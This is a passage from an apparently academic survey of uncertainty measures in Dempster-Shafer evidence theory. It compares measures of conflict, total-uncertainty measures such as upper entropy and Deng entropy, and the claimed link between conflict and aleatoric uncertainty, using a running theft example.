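Conflict also depends on the number of sources. For n independent copies of body (1), the share of mass on incompatible claims is 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 0.75 for three copies and 0.998 for ten. Smarandache and colleagues call this quantity auto-conflict. A large group of sources can therefore have a k near 1 without any disagreement.

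### Separating internal conflict from conflict between sources

Daniel proposes that k mixes the internal conflict I of each source with the conflict C between them:

k(m₁, m₂) ≤ I(m₁) + I(m₂) + C(m₁, m₂).

Identical sources should have no conflict between them, so k(m, m) is at most 2I(m). Daniel also assumes that I(m) is at most k(m, m). For body (1), the internal conflict then lies between 1/4 and 1/2. In the milder version of Zadeh's example, each physician's internal conflict lies between 0.09 and 0.18, and Daniel puts the conflict between them at 0.81 to 0.99. But the 0.81 assumes the lowest internal conflicts. With the highest, the inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.99 − 0.36 = 0.63, though most of k still comes from the disagreement between the physicians.

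Daniel had no exact formula for C, so he also tried an approach based on plausibility. Here internal conflict is

1 − max Pl({x}), over all answers x.

It is 0 exactly when some answer lies in every focal set, which is the compromise suggested earlier for partial overlap. Body (4) therefore scores 0. The register with three overlapping pairs scores 1/3, because each suspect is missing from a third of the pages.

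To find the conflict between two sources, Daniel rescales each source's plausibilities for single answers so that they sum to 1. A source supports an answer if its rescaled value is above 1/n and opposes it if the value is below 1/n. For each answer that one source supports and the other opposes, he takes half the difference between the two values. He then adds these up and caps the total at k. Without the cap, certainty that a did it would conflict with certainty that a or b did, although both can be true. Two copies of body (1) now score 0, and the physicians with masses of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.9.

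This is a clear improvement on k, but the threshold of 1/n means that the conflict can change with the size of the frame even when the sources stay the same. Suppose one source gives a 0.7 and b 0.3, and another is certain of a. If a and b are the only suspects, both sources oppose b and the conflict is 0. If the frame also contains c and d, whom both sources exclude, the threshold drops from 1/2 to 1/4. The source that gave b 0.3 now counts as supporting b, and the conflict rises to 0.15.

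Daniel (2011), in *Non-conflicting and Conflicting Parts of Belief Functions*, found an exact way to separate out internal conflict for frames with only two answers. Any body of evidence short of certainty is the Dempster combination of one part without internal conflict and another that favours neither answer. For example, evidence with masses of 0.5 on a and 0.3 on b splits into one part with 0.29 on a and none on b, and another with 0.375 on each. He left larger frames as an open problem.

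Harmanec measured conflict by how much uncertainty increases when we combine the sources, as Daniel explains in *A Comparison of Plausibility Conflict and of Conflict Based on Amount of Uncertainty*. Uncertainty here means the largest Shannon entropy in the credal set. If one source gives 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b, and another gives 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b, each has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Their combination has 1 bit, so the conflict is 0.28 bits. Two copies of body (1) have no conflict, as one would want, but Zadeh's physicians have none either, because their combined evidence is certain. Harmanec's measure shows whether combining the evidence made us less certain, which may not happen even when the sources disagree almost completely.

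### Which properties should a measure have?

Destercke and Burger start from plain sets, which conflict if they are disjoint, and treat conflict between sources as the inconsistency that results from combining them. They require a measure of conflict to be symmetric and not to increase when a source becomes less precise. Combining a source with total ignorance should add no conflict beyond the source's own inconsistency. The measure should not rely on unsupported assumptions about how the sources depend on each other. It should be 0 only if the sources do not conflict, and reach its maximum only if no focal set of one overlaps any focal set of the other.

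Destercke and Burger consider two meanings of "do not conflict". In the weaker sense, every focal set of one source overlaps every focal set of the other, and the corresponding measure of conflict is k. In the stronger sense, a single answer lies in all the focal sets of both sources, and the measure is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any answer after combination without normalisation. Suppose one source has 0.6 on {a,b} and 0.4 on {a,c}, while another has 0.5 on {b,c} and 0.5 on {a,b,c}. Every pair overlaps, so k is 0. But a is the most plausible answer for the first source and the least plausible for the second, and the stronger measure gives 0.4. The stronger measure also picks up internal conflict, so Destercke and Burger think k is better suited to conflict between sources.

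Destercke and Burger do not require conflict between identical sources to be zero, as Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah (2019) note in *Several shades of conflict*. Martin (2019) does require this in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*. No measure can satisfy both lists of requirements if the sources are independent. Two copies of body (1) contain the disjoint focal sets {a} and {b}, so the conflict between them must be positive under Destercke and Burger's list and 0 under Martin's.

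For comparing opinions, Martin's requirement is more natural, but his measure has a serious flaw. It multiplies the distance between two bodies of evidence by 1 minus a degree of inclusion. In one version, the degree of inclusion is 1 if every focal set of one source lies inside some focal set of the other. Suppose one source assigns 0.99 to a and 0.01 to b, and another assigns 0.01 to a and 0.99 to b. Their focal sets are the same, so this version gives a conflict of 0 even though the opinions are nearly opposite.

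### Contradiction as distance

Smarandache and colleagues reserve "conflict" for two or more bodies of evidence and use "contradiction" for one that contradicts itself. Like Yager, they compare the evidence with certainty about each of its focal sets, but they use a distance where he used the weight of conflict:

Contr(m) = c Σ m(A) d(m, m_A).

Here m_A puts all its mass on A, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The distance d between two bodies of evidence is given by

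d² = ½ Σ [m₁(A) − m₂(A)] [m₁(B) − m₂(B)] |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, over all pairs of sets A and B.

With c = 2, contradiction is 1 for bodies (1) and (3), 0.82 for body (4) and 0 for body (2). Smarandache and colleagues take 1 to be the maximum, but an equal division among four suspects gives 1.22, so c must be smaller for larger frames to keep the maximum at 1. Nested evidence with 0.8 on {a} and 0.2 on {a,b} has a contradiction of 0.45, much higher than its discord or strife.

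They use the same distance to measure conflict between two sources. This distance is 0 for identical sources, which fixes the main fault of k. But as Martin points out, it is generally positive between a source and total ignorance. A witness who saw nothing would then count as disagreeing with everyone who saw something.

### What disagreement can reveal

If two witnesses clear different halves of the list of suspects, one of them may be wrong, or both may be right and the thief is not on the list. Smets therefore leaves the conflicting mass k on the empty set instead of normalising. In his account, this mass can mean either that the true answer lies outside the frame or that the sources conflict, and which one applies can't be determined from the value of k.

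If an unreliable source is causing the conflict, we can discount it by multiplying its masses by a reliability α and moving the rest to the whole frame. When there is no record from which to learn α, Martin estimates it from how much the source conflicts with the others. This can penalise a single correct source among several mistaken ones. Discounting can also hide useful information. Pichon and colleagues give the example of maritime security, where inconsistent information may reveal that a ship is falsifying its identification signal.

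Unlike randomness, conflict between sources suggests that at least one of them is wrong. Two tosses of a coin can land differently without anyone having made a mistake, but two witnesses who report different results for the same toss cannot both be right.

### Variability, incompleteness and inconsistency

Didier Dubois divides uncertainty by its origin into variability, incompleteness and inconsistency. *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories* (Dubois, 2019) illustrates variability with the rainfall in Siena, which changes from day to day, and incompleteness with the birth date of Brazil's president, which is fixed but known only roughly to most people. Inconsistency arises when testimonies conflict, and it becomes more likely as sources are added. IRIT's *Formal Representations of Uncertainty* describes inconsistency as a result of too much information. In another presentation,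 Dubois assigns probability to randomness, sets to incompleteness, and methods such as aggregation and argumentation to inconsistency.

This division does not match the one between conflict and non-specificity. Half the mass on a and half on b can represent a fair coin toss (variability), a register whose current page we cannot identify (incompleteness), or a contradiction between two equally reliable informants (inconsistency). The masses do not show which of these applies, which is a problem for anyone who equates conflict with chance. The tutorial *Some of the things you wanted to know about uncertainty* restricts variability to generic information, such as the behaviour of a population. On that view, evidence about who committed a particular theft contains no variability.

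Disagreement between sources does not always become conflict in the combined evidence. For Zadeh's physicians, with masses of 0.99 and 0.01, the result depends on the combination rule. Daniel lists the outcomes of four alternatives to Dempster's rule, including Yager's, which moves the conflicting mass k to the whole frame, and Dubois and Prade's, which moves the product of each incompatible pair's masses to the union of the two sets. Averaging the masses is another option.

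| Rule | Main result | Conflict (Yager's entropy) | Non-specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Tumour, 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Yager | Any of the three, 0.9999 | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Dubois and Prade | Contusion or meningitis, 0.98 | about 0 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Average | Contusion 0.495, meningitis 0.495 | 1.07 bits | 0 bits |

The physicians' opinions are the same in every row. When we choose a rule, we make assumptions about the physicians' reliability and independence, and those assumptions determine whether their disagreement becomes conflict, non-specificity or no uncertainty at all.

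## Can conflict and non-specificity be added into one total?

For Zadeh's two physicians, averaging their opinions leaves about 1 bit of conflict, while Dubois and Prade's rule leaves about 1 bit of non-specificity. To tell whether those two results are equally uncertain, we need a single scale for both kinds of uncertainty. Engineers also need one to give less weight to the more uncertain sensors when they combine several, as Pellegrini and Brunelli describe. The total with the best mathematical properties is not a sum of conflict and non-specificity. Adding them is the obvious approach because both are measured in bits, but the resulting sums have undesirable mathematical properties.

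### What should a total satisfy?

*Maximum of entropy for belief intervals under Evidence Theory* (Moral-García and Abellán, 2020) lists six requirements for a total T. Klir and Wierman set out the first five, and Abellán and Masegosa later added monotonicity.

- Agreement with Shannon: if all the mass lies on single answers, T is the Shannon entropy.
- Agreement with Hartley: if one set A has all the mass, T is log₂ |A|.
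- Range: for n answers, T lies between 0 and log₂ n.
- Subadditivity: T for two questions together is at most the sum of T for each separately.
- Additivity: if the two questions are independent, T for both together equals that sum.
- Monotonicity: if the credal set of m₁ lies inside the credal set of m₂, then T(m₁) ≤ T(m₂).

Monotonicity has no counterpart in probability theory, because one probability distribution never contains another.

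The requirements overlap. The credal set of vacuous evidence contains all the others, so monotonicity and agreement with Hartley already imply that T cannot exceed log₂ n. *Toward a Characterization of Uncertainty Measure for the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Harmanec, 2013; first published in 1995) derives the agreement with Shannon and Hartley from additivity, subadditivity and some simpler conditions, such as that T must not depend on the names of the answers, must change continuously with the masses, and must not fall when mass moves to a larger set. Two conventions then fix the units by counting an even split between two answers as 1 bit, and total ignorance about two answers as 1 bit too. Some researchers reject the convention about total ignorance, as we will see.

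### Why the early sums fail

Lamata and Moral proposed the first total in 1988. They added Yager's dissonance to the generalised Hartley measure, GH:

−Σ m(A) log₂ Pl(A) + Σ m(A) log₂ |A| = −Σ m(A) log₂ [Pl(A)/|A|].

Klir and Ramer did the same with discord, and Klir and Parviz with strife.

These sums also violate monotonicity, by a wider margin than they violate subadditivity. In body (1) of the theft, one page of the register lists a and the other lists b, so each sum is 1 bit. Suppose a clerk finds that the page listing a should have listed b as well. The masses become 1/2 on {a,b} and 1/2 on {b}. GH rises from 0 to 0.5 bits, but dissonance falls from 1 bit to 0 because b is now on both pages, so the total falls to 0.5 bits. With discord or strife instead of dissonance, the total falls to 0.71 bits.

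The correction only took information away, since one page that used to clear b no longer does. An even split between a and b is still admissible, so uncertainty should not fall even if b now looks more suspicious.

Pal, Bezdek and Hemasinha approached the problem differently in 1993. They listed requirements for the uncertainty of a single focal set, proved that only log₂ [|A|/m(A)] satisfies them, and averaged it over the focal sets:

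Σ m(A) log₂ [|A|/m(A)] = −Σ m(A) log₂ m(A) + GH(m).

The conflict term here is the Shannon entropy of the masses, which ignores whether the focal sets overlap. The measure therefore gives the same total of 2 bits to body (3), whose pages have no suspect in common, and to body (4), whose pages share b. It can also go far above the required range. *Fractal-based Belief Entropy* (Zhou and Deng, 2020) gives its maximum as log₂(n × 2ⁿ⁻¹), which is 5 bits for four suspects, compared with 2 bits for total ignorance.

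### Upper entropy

The largest Shannon entropy in the credal set satisfies all six requirements:

Hmax(m) = max H(p), over all p in C(m).

This measure is known as upper entropy or aggregate uncertainty. Pellegrini and Brunelli trace it to a 1991 paper by Inuiguchi, Maekawa and Kume. Maeda and Ichihashi used it as one term of a sum in 1993, and Harmanec and Klir proposed it by itself as a total in 1994.

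To calculate upper entropy, we look for the admissible distribution closest to uniform. We find the set A with the highest value of Bel(A)/|A|, taking the largest such set if there is a tie, and give each of its members that probability. We then remove A, replace the belief in every remaining set B with Bel(A ∪ B) − Bel(A), and repeat. Harmanec credits this kind of algorithm to Meyerowitz and colleagues and, independently, to his own group. For body (4), {a,b,c} has the highest ratio, 1/3, so each of the three suspects gets probability 1/3 and upper entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

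Upper entropy inherits its good properties from Shannon entropy. For two questions, let p be the admissible joint distribution with the highest entropy. The entropy of p is at most the sum of the entropies of its marginals, the distributions it implies for each question separately. Each marginal belongs to the credal set for its own question, so its entropy is at most the upper entropy there, which proves subadditivity. If the evidence on the two questions is independent, we can multiply the highest-entropy distributions for each to get an admissible joint distribution, which gives additivity. Monotonicity holds because the maximum over a set cannot fall when the set grows.

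Harmanec also proved that no measure T satisfying his conditions can be smaller than upper entropy. Let p be any distribution in the credal set of m. We can turn p into m by moving mass from single answers to larger sets, which never lowers T. So T(m) is at least T(p), which is the Shannon entropy of p. This holds for every p in the credal set, including the one with the highest entropy. He left open whether any other measure satisfies the conditions.

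An awkward consequence of the proof is that no measure meeting Harmanec's conditions can serve as a test of independence, as Shannon entropy does in probability theory. In Klir's example, one page of the register pairs a with the front door and b with the back, and the other pairs them the opposite way. Upper entropy is 1 bit for the person, 1 bit for the door and 2 bits for both together, as if the questions were unrelated. But the register does connect them, because if we learn that a did it, the pages give different doors and our ignorance about the door becomes an even split. Any measure that meets the conditions must also give 2 bits for both together, since it cannot be less than upper entropy or more than 1 + 1. Harmanec credits the first counterexample of this kind to Vejnarová.

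### Evidence that upper entropy cannot tell apart

If there are only two suspects, a mass function amounts to an interval for the probability that suspect a did it, from belief to plausibility. Shannon entropy is highest at 1/2, so every interval that contains 1/2 has an upper entropy of 1 bit. An investigator could begin in total ignorance, with the interval [0, 1], narrow it to [0.3, 0.6], and finally establish that the probability is exactly 0.5. Upper entropy would be 1 bit at every stage.

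In a larger frame, upper entropy is log₂ n whenever the uniform distribution is admissible, which happens when no set A has a belief above |A|/n. Body (3) satisfies this condition, so its upper entropy is 2 bits, the same as if there were no register. Body (4) has the same upper entropy as a register in which both pages list a, b and c.

Abellán and Masegosa defend upper entropy against the criticism that it is insensitive to changes in the evidence. Their argument, according to Moral-García and Abellán, is that a rise in non-specificity can lower conflict, and vice versa, so the total can stay the same while its parts change. They therefore require a total to respond to changes in the evidence either directly or through its parts. This is a reasonable answer if there is a good way to divide upper entropy into parts.

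### Two ways to split it

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* presents subtraction as a possible way to obtain the parts. Let Hmin be the lower entropy, the smallest Shannon entropy in the credal set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman set two versions side by side:

Hmax = GH + (Hmax − GH);

Hmax = Hmin + (Hmax − Hmin).

In the first, GH is the non-specificity and the remainder is the conflict. In the second, which Abellán, Klir and Moral proposed in 2006, the lower entropy is the conflict and the gap between the upper and lower entropies is the non-specificity.

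The interval [0.3, 0.6] corresponds to masses of 0.3 on {a}, 0.4 on {b} and 0.3 on {a,b}. GH is 0.30 bits, so the first split leaves 0.70 bits of conflict. The Shannon entropy is 0.88 bits at 0.3 and 0.97 bits at 0.6, so the lower entropy is 0.88 bits and the second split leaves only 0.12 bits of non-specificity.

| Evidence | Upper entropy | Split using GH: conflict, non-specificity | Split using lower entropy: conflict, non-specificity |
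|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Split | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (2) Coarse | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (3) Disjoint pairs | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (4) Overlapping pairs | 1.585 | 0.585, 1 | 0, 1.585 |
| Three pairs: ab, bc, ac | 1.585 | 0.585, 1 | 0.918, 0.667 |
| Interval [0.3, 0.6] | 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Informant: 0.8 on {a}, 0.2 on Ω | 1.04 | 0.64, 0.40 | 0, 1.04 |
| Vacuous: all mass on Ω | 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

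For mass functions, the remainder in the first split is never negative. Dividing the mass of each focal set equally among its members gives an admissible distribution that is a weighted average of uniform distributions over the focal sets. Its entropy is at least the weighted average of their entropies, which is GH, so upper entropy is also at least GH. For other credal sets, GH can exceed upper entropy, making the remainder negative.

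The remainder is not a convincing measure of conflict, though. The informant's tip has nested focal sets and nothing in it counts against a, yet it gets 0.64 bits of conflict, more than twice its strife. Most of this seems to come from not knowing whether the informant is reliable, which is uncertainty but not disagreement. The first split also gives the same values to body (4) and the register with three overlapping pairs, although only body (4) has someone, b, who is on every page.

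Lower entropy does better in both cases. It is 0 exactly when some answer lies in every focal set. But the non-specificity in the second split is then hard to interpret. It is 1.585 bits for body (4), although neither page lists more than two suspects. It also depends on where an interval lies. The intervals [0, 0.1] and [0.45, 0.55] are equally wide and GH is 0.1 bits for each, but this non-specificity is 0.47 bits for the first and 0.007 bits for the second.

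Chau and colleagues object that the gap violates monotonicity. This can't be right for nested credal sets, because enlarging a set cannot lower its largest entropy or raise its smallest. But the gap can stay the same as the set grows. It is 0.12 bits for [0.3, 0.5], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.7].

González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object more broadly that a part obtained by subtraction has no clear meaning of its own. Adding the two measures that do have a meaning, GH and lower entropy, avoids subtraction, but the sum doesn't always equal upper entropy. For the interval [0.3, 0.6] they sum to 1.18 bits, more than the 1 bit allowed for two answers, and for body (4) they sum to 1 bit, well below the upper entropy of 1.585. So we can keep at most one of them as a part of upper entropy.

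Moral-García and Abellán are more concerned about the difficulty of calculating upper entropy. They replace the credal set with a larger one, constrained only by the belief and plausibility of each single answer, and take the highest entropy in that set. This is easier to calculate but ignores evidence about groups of answers. Suppose {a,b} has mass 0.8 and {c,d} has 0.2. Upper entropy is 1.72 bits, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Under the new measure, c and d can each have a probability of 0.2, which gives 1.97 bits, close to the 2 bits of total ignorance. Additivity and subadditivity also have to be redefined for this measure, using the belief-plausibility intervals for each question. Pellegrini and Brunelli think the calculation is no longer a serious obstacle, since upper entropy can now be computed efficiently except in extreme cases.

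### Adding GH to upper entropy

Maeda and Ichihashi's total is the sum Hmax + GH. It reflects the changes that leave upper entropy unchanged. As the investigator's interval narrows from [0, 1] to [0.3, 0.6] and then to 0.5, the total falls from 2 bits to 1.3 and then to 1. Upper entropy and GH are both additive, subadditive and monotone on mass functions, so the sum is too. The sum also equals Shannon entropy for a probability distribution, because GH is then 0.

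The sum does not agree with the Hartley measure, though, which is log₂ n for total ignorance about n answers. The sum is 2 log₂ n, or 4 bits for four suspects. It arguably counts non-specificity twice, since upper entropy already includes non-specificity.

Abellán and Moral (1999), in *Completing a Total Uncertainty Measure in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, think the sum is still incomplete. They compare two bodies of evidence about three answers, a, b and c. The first gives 0.4 to the whole frame and 0.2 to each single answer. The second gives 0.2 to the whole frame, about 0.317 to the pair {b,c} and about 0.161 to each single answer. Both have a GH of 0.63 bits and an upper entropy of 1.585 bits, so the sum is the same for both, although the first supports all the answers equally and the second favours b and c. They therefore add a third term, which measures how far the uniform distribution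 lies from the edge of the credal set. It is 0.063 bits for the first body and 0.002 for the second. The correction works in their example, but the new total is no longer additive. It also rates evidence as more uncertain when its admissible distributions surround the uniform one, which not everyone will find intuitive.

### Jiroušek and Shenoy's entropies

Jiroušek and Shenoy object to upper entropy and to Maeda and Ichihashi's sum for a different reason. Both measures depend on the credal set, which they consider incompatible with Dempster's rule. Suppose one informant names a, another names b, and each has reliability 0.5. The first credal set contains the distributions in which a has probability at least 0.5, and the second contains those in which b does. The two sets share only the even split between a and b. Dempster's rule instead gives masses of 1/3 to {a}, 1/3 to {b} and 1/3 to the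 whole frame, so the combined credal set contains many distributions that at least one of the original sets excludes.

They rely instead on the rescaled plausibilities of the single answers, which they call the plausibility transform and which we can write as Pt. Their total is

H(Pt) + GH(m).

The plausibility transform gives the same probabilities whether we combine two bodies of evidence by Dempster's rule and then transform the result, or transform each body first and then multiply the probabilities. Dividing each mass equally among the members of its focal set does not have this property. In one example there are 70 possible answers. The first has mass 0.30, the second has 0.01, and the set of all answers except the first has 0.69. Equal division makes the first answer 15 times as probable as the second. A second, independent body of evidence with the same masses should raise this ratio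 to 225, but combining the two by Dempster's rule and then dividing equally gives a ratio of only 4.3.

People who use Dempster's rule have good reason to accept the argument, but the first term still assigns some conflict to body (2).

The total isn't monotone either, although Moral-García and Abellán list it as monotone. Suppose there are 64 suspects and 64 equally likely pages, each naming a different suspect. The total is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. Now add suspect a's name to the 63 pages that lack it. Every page still allows everyone it allowed before, and the uniform distribution is still admissible. But a now has plausibility 1 and everyone else has 1/64. After rescaling, a gets about half the probability, so H(Pt) falls to 3.97 bits. GH is only 0.98, so the total drops to 4.95 bits. Jiroušek and Shenoy could accept this result, because they reject monotonicity for credal sets as a requirement.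 A later version of their work, *A new definition of entropy of belief functions in the Dempster-Shafer theory* (Jiroušek and Shenoy, 2018), lists six desired properties, four from Shannon's entropy and two from the philosophy of the theory.

They also tried to preserve the property that matters most in Shannon's own theory. In probability theory, the entropy of two variables equals the entropy of the first plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. Jiroušek and Shenoy (2018), in *A Decomposable Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, obtain a similar rule with

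Hq(m) = Σ (−1)^|A| Q(A) log₂ Q(A),

where the sum runs over all non-empty sets and Q(A) is the total mass of the focal sets that contain A. The rule applies to evidence that someone has built from a body of evidence about the first variable and conditional evidence about the second, which is not possible for every joint mass function.

For body (4), Q is 1/2 for {a}, 1 for {b} and 1/2 for {c}, so the single suspects contribute 1 bit in total. Q is also 1/2 for each of the two pairs, which together contribute −1 bit, so the entropy is 0. It is 0 whenever all the focal sets share an answer, including for total ignorance. This entropy therefore measures conflict, not total uncertainty, and Jiroušek and Shenoy say that its zeros suggest a measure of dissonance. It can also be negative, as for the register with three overlapping pairs, where it is −0.415 bits. They do not consider this serious,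 because Shannon's entropy for continuous variables can be negative too. But a register in which no suspect fits every page should hardly contain less conflict than one in which both pages agree.

### Deng entropy

The most widely used total is Deng entropy, which Yong Deng published in 2016:

−Σ m(A) log₂ [m(A)/(2^|A| − 1)] = Σ m(A) log₂ (2^|A| − 1) − Σ m(A) log₂ m(A).

The formula's first term serves as non-specificity and its second as conflict. A focal set with |A| members has 2^|A| − 1 non-empty subsets, and the formula counts all of them as open alternatives instead of just the members. For body (2), where both pages list a and b, it gives log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, because it counts {a}, {b} and {a,b} as three alternatives. But exactly one answer in a frame is true, so {a,b} is not a third way the theft could have happened.

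Deng entropy has the same conflict term as Pal, Bezdek and Hemasinha's total, which ignores overlap. Moral-García and Abellán find that Deng entropy satisfies only one of the six requirements, agreement with Shannon. It is not additive, although Zhou and Deng describe it that way. For two unrelated questions with two possible answers each, total ignorance scores 1.585 bits on each question, which adds up to 3.17, but log₂ 15, or 3.91, on both together.

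The maximum also does not occur at total ignorance, as Zhou and Deng acknowledge. It occurs when each subset A of the frame has a mass proportional to 2^|A| − 1, and its value is log₂(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ) for a frame of n elements. For four suspects the maximum is 6.02 bits, while total ignorance gives 3.91.

| Evidence about the four suspects | Upper entropy | Dissonance + GH | Upper entropy + GH | Plausibility transform + GH | Deng entropy |
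|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2) Coarse | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.585 |
| (3) Disjoint pairs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.585 |
| (4) Overlapping pairs | 1.585 | 1 | 2.585 | 2.5 | 2.585 |
| Uniform: mass 1/4 on each suspect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vacuous: all mass on Ω | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.907 |

Deng entropy remains popular despite these faults. Pellegrini and Brunelli reviewed 65 uncertainty measures, 43 of them from the last decade, and traced how they influenced one another. Deng entropy directly influenced 15 others, more than twice as many as any other measure in evidence theory did. Its main applications are in combining sensor data, diagnosing faults and making decisions. Pellegrini and Brunelli complain that many newer measures are small variations on older ones, supported by a few numerical examples instead of proofs. They also quote Dezert and Tchamova's verdict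 that Deng entropy is "obviously not effective".

### Is total ignorance more uncertain than a uniform distribution?

The first two requirements give total ignorance and a uniform distribution the same total, log₂ n. Jiroušek and Shenoy reject agreement with Hartley because they consider total ignorance more uncertain. On their scale, information and uncertainty always add up to 2 log₂ n, so total ignorance about four suspects contains no information and the uniform distribution contains 2 bits. Abellán and Moral say that if total ignorance is more uncertain than a uniform distribution, the total's range has to be wider than log₂ n.

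Harmanec replies, in effect, that the cause of uncertainty does not matter for some purposes. For example, someone designing a code for messages has no reason to care whether the uncertainty comes from imprecision or from conflict. With four possible messages, two bits per message are enough in either case, so the task never requires 4 bits, and no code can guarantee an average below two. In general, upper entropy is the shortest average length that a code can guarantee for every admissible distribution, apart from rounding to whole digits.

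The difference does matter to a gambler. A bet that pays 3 if a is the thief and loses 1 otherwise has an expected value of 0 if the four suspects are equally probable, but under total ignorance the expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. This supports Jiroušek and Shenoy's claim that the two states of knowledge are different, but it doesn't follow that total ignorance should have a larger total. Both splits of upper entropy already distinguish the two states, giving the uniform distribution 2 bits of conflict and total ignorance 2 bits of non-specificity. A wider scale makes sense if the total is meant to measure all missing information, including information about probabilities, but log₂ n seems the better limit if it is meant to measure uncertainty about who did it.

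Recent work has not settled the question, and some of it changes the requirements. González-García and colleagues do not require additivity, subadditivity or agreement with Hartley. They measure total uncertainty as a distance from certainty. For each answer, they find the admissible distribution that is furthest from certainty about that answer, and then they choose the answer for which this distance is smallest. If the distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any proposition, the total simplifies to

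1 − max Bel({x}), over all answers x.

This total is the highest chance of error for the safest single guess. It is 0.75 for a uniform distribution over four suspects and 1 for total ignorance, so ignorance counts as more uncertain. But it is also 1 for body (2), where the register rules out c and d. In a paper on the effectiveness of such measures, Dezert and Tchamova (2022) require total ignorance to score higher when there are more possible answers. This total does not meet that requirement. It suits a classifier that has to choose one label, but an investigator would want the total to fall when the list of suspects is halved.

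Another approach is to ask what a total can be used for. *About Twenty-Five Naughty Entropies in Belief Function Theory* (Jiroušek and Kratochvíl, 2025) examines whether 25 entropies can define the information that variables share, which a program could then use to learn a model from data.

Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026) question whether we should add conflict and non-specificity at all. A sum lets more of one make up for less of the other at a fixed rate, and they point out that nobody in this literature has discussed when this is justified. They also call the equal weights arbitrary, especially since the two terms can have different ranges. In Pal, Bezdek and Hemasinha's total for four suspects, for example, the conflict term can reach 3.9 bits, but GH can reach only 2.

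Lower entropy and GH both run from 0 to log₂ n, so the objection about ranges does not apply to them. The objection about weights still does, even though both are measured in bits, because only convention makes an even split between two suspects count for as much as total ignorance about the same two. Pellegrini and Brunelli suggest that combining the two terms non-additively might work better, but they do not propose a formula. Keeping two separate numbers, as Yager originally did, avoids having to weight one against the other but leaves many bodies of evidence unranked.

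## Is conflict aleatoric and non-specificity epistemic?

Machine learning researchers want to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately because more data will help a classifier that is unsure from having seen too few examples, but won't help if the outcome itself is partly random. Several papers say that evidence theory already has both measures, with non-specificity for epistemic uncertainty and conflict for aleatoric uncertainty. This is right in some cases, but you can't tell which ones from the masses alone.

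Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe conflict and non-specificity as "in direct correspondence" with aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker write in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that people sometimes call aleatoric uncertainty conflict and epistemic uncertainty non-specificity. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier make the same claim without the "sometimes" in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), and Hofman and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms in their 2026 paper on *probly*. Manchingal and colleagues write in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* that the two pairs "directly parallel" each other, and the same sentence appears in *Epistemic Deep Learning*. Chau and colleagues report only that some literature calls epistemic uncertainty non-specificity.

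These judgements are not independent, because Eyke Hüllermeier is an author of the first four papers and the two that speak of a parallel cite his survey with Waegeman. Manchingal and colleagues infer the parallel directly from the definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which works only if conflict is a kind of randomness. Conflict is also called "randomness", but the usual measures of it only have to agree with Shannon entropy when the evidence is a probability distribution, and a probability need not come from a random process.

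The *probly* paper adds to the confusion by calling upper entropy the standard measure of conflict, though it usually measures total uncertainty. In body of evidence (2) from the theft example, both pages of the register list a and b, so they don't conflict, but upper entropy is still 1 bit.

### The case for the match

Suppose we know that a coin is fair. The evidence about the next toss then has mass 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails, which gives 1 bit of conflict and no non-specificity, and the only uncertainty comes from chance. If we instead know nothing about the coin's bias, all the mass goes on {heads, tails}, which gives 1 bit of non-specificity and no conflict. This uncertainty comes from our lack of knowledge about the coin.

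Tossing the unknown coin gradually turns the second situation into something like the first. One simple learning rule, a case of what statisticians call the imprecise Dirichlet model, adds two imaginary tosses to the real ones and leaves their results open. After h heads in N tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between

h/(N + 2) and (h + 2)/(N + 2).

Before the first toss this interval is [0, 1]. After two heads and two tails it is [1/3, 2/3], with 0.33 bits of non-specificity and a lower entropy of 0.92 bits. After 49 of each it is [0.49, 0.51], with only 0.02 bits of non-specificity and a lower entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is due to chance rather than ignorance.

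Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a more general reason for using sets to represent ignorance. We can add a candidate to a set without making the others less possible. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another, and it is hard to say what a "weaker" state of knowledge would be. They regard Shannon entropy as a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, and therefore of how predictable an experiment's outcome is, which is closer to chance than to ignorance.

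They also describe version space learning, in which the match is exact. A fixed rule determines every outcome, the examples contain no errors, and the learner keeps every rule that fits them. If the remaining rules disagree about a new case, the prediction is the set of their answers. Nothing in this process is random. The evidence has a single focal set, so conflict is 0 and all the uncertainty is non-specificity.

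In ordinary classification, conflict and chance tend to appear together. In earlier work with Klaus Brinker, Hüllermeier used "conflict" for a new case that lies among examples of more than one class, and "ignorance" for a case with few examples nearby. The examples are observations of a repeated process, and they contradict each other when the process is random. This probably explains why matching conflict with chance seems natural to people who build classifiers. Conflict is a good sign of chance when the evidence consists of repeated observations, but evidence about a theft is usually not of that kind.

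### Cases that separate the two pairs

The following cases all involve two possible answers. In each case, lower entropy, confusion, dissonance, discord and strife give the same value for conflict.

| Case | Conflict | Non-specificity | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin before the toss | 1 bit | 0 bits | Chance |
| Fair coin after the toss, under someone's hand | 1 bit | 0 bits | Nobody has looked |
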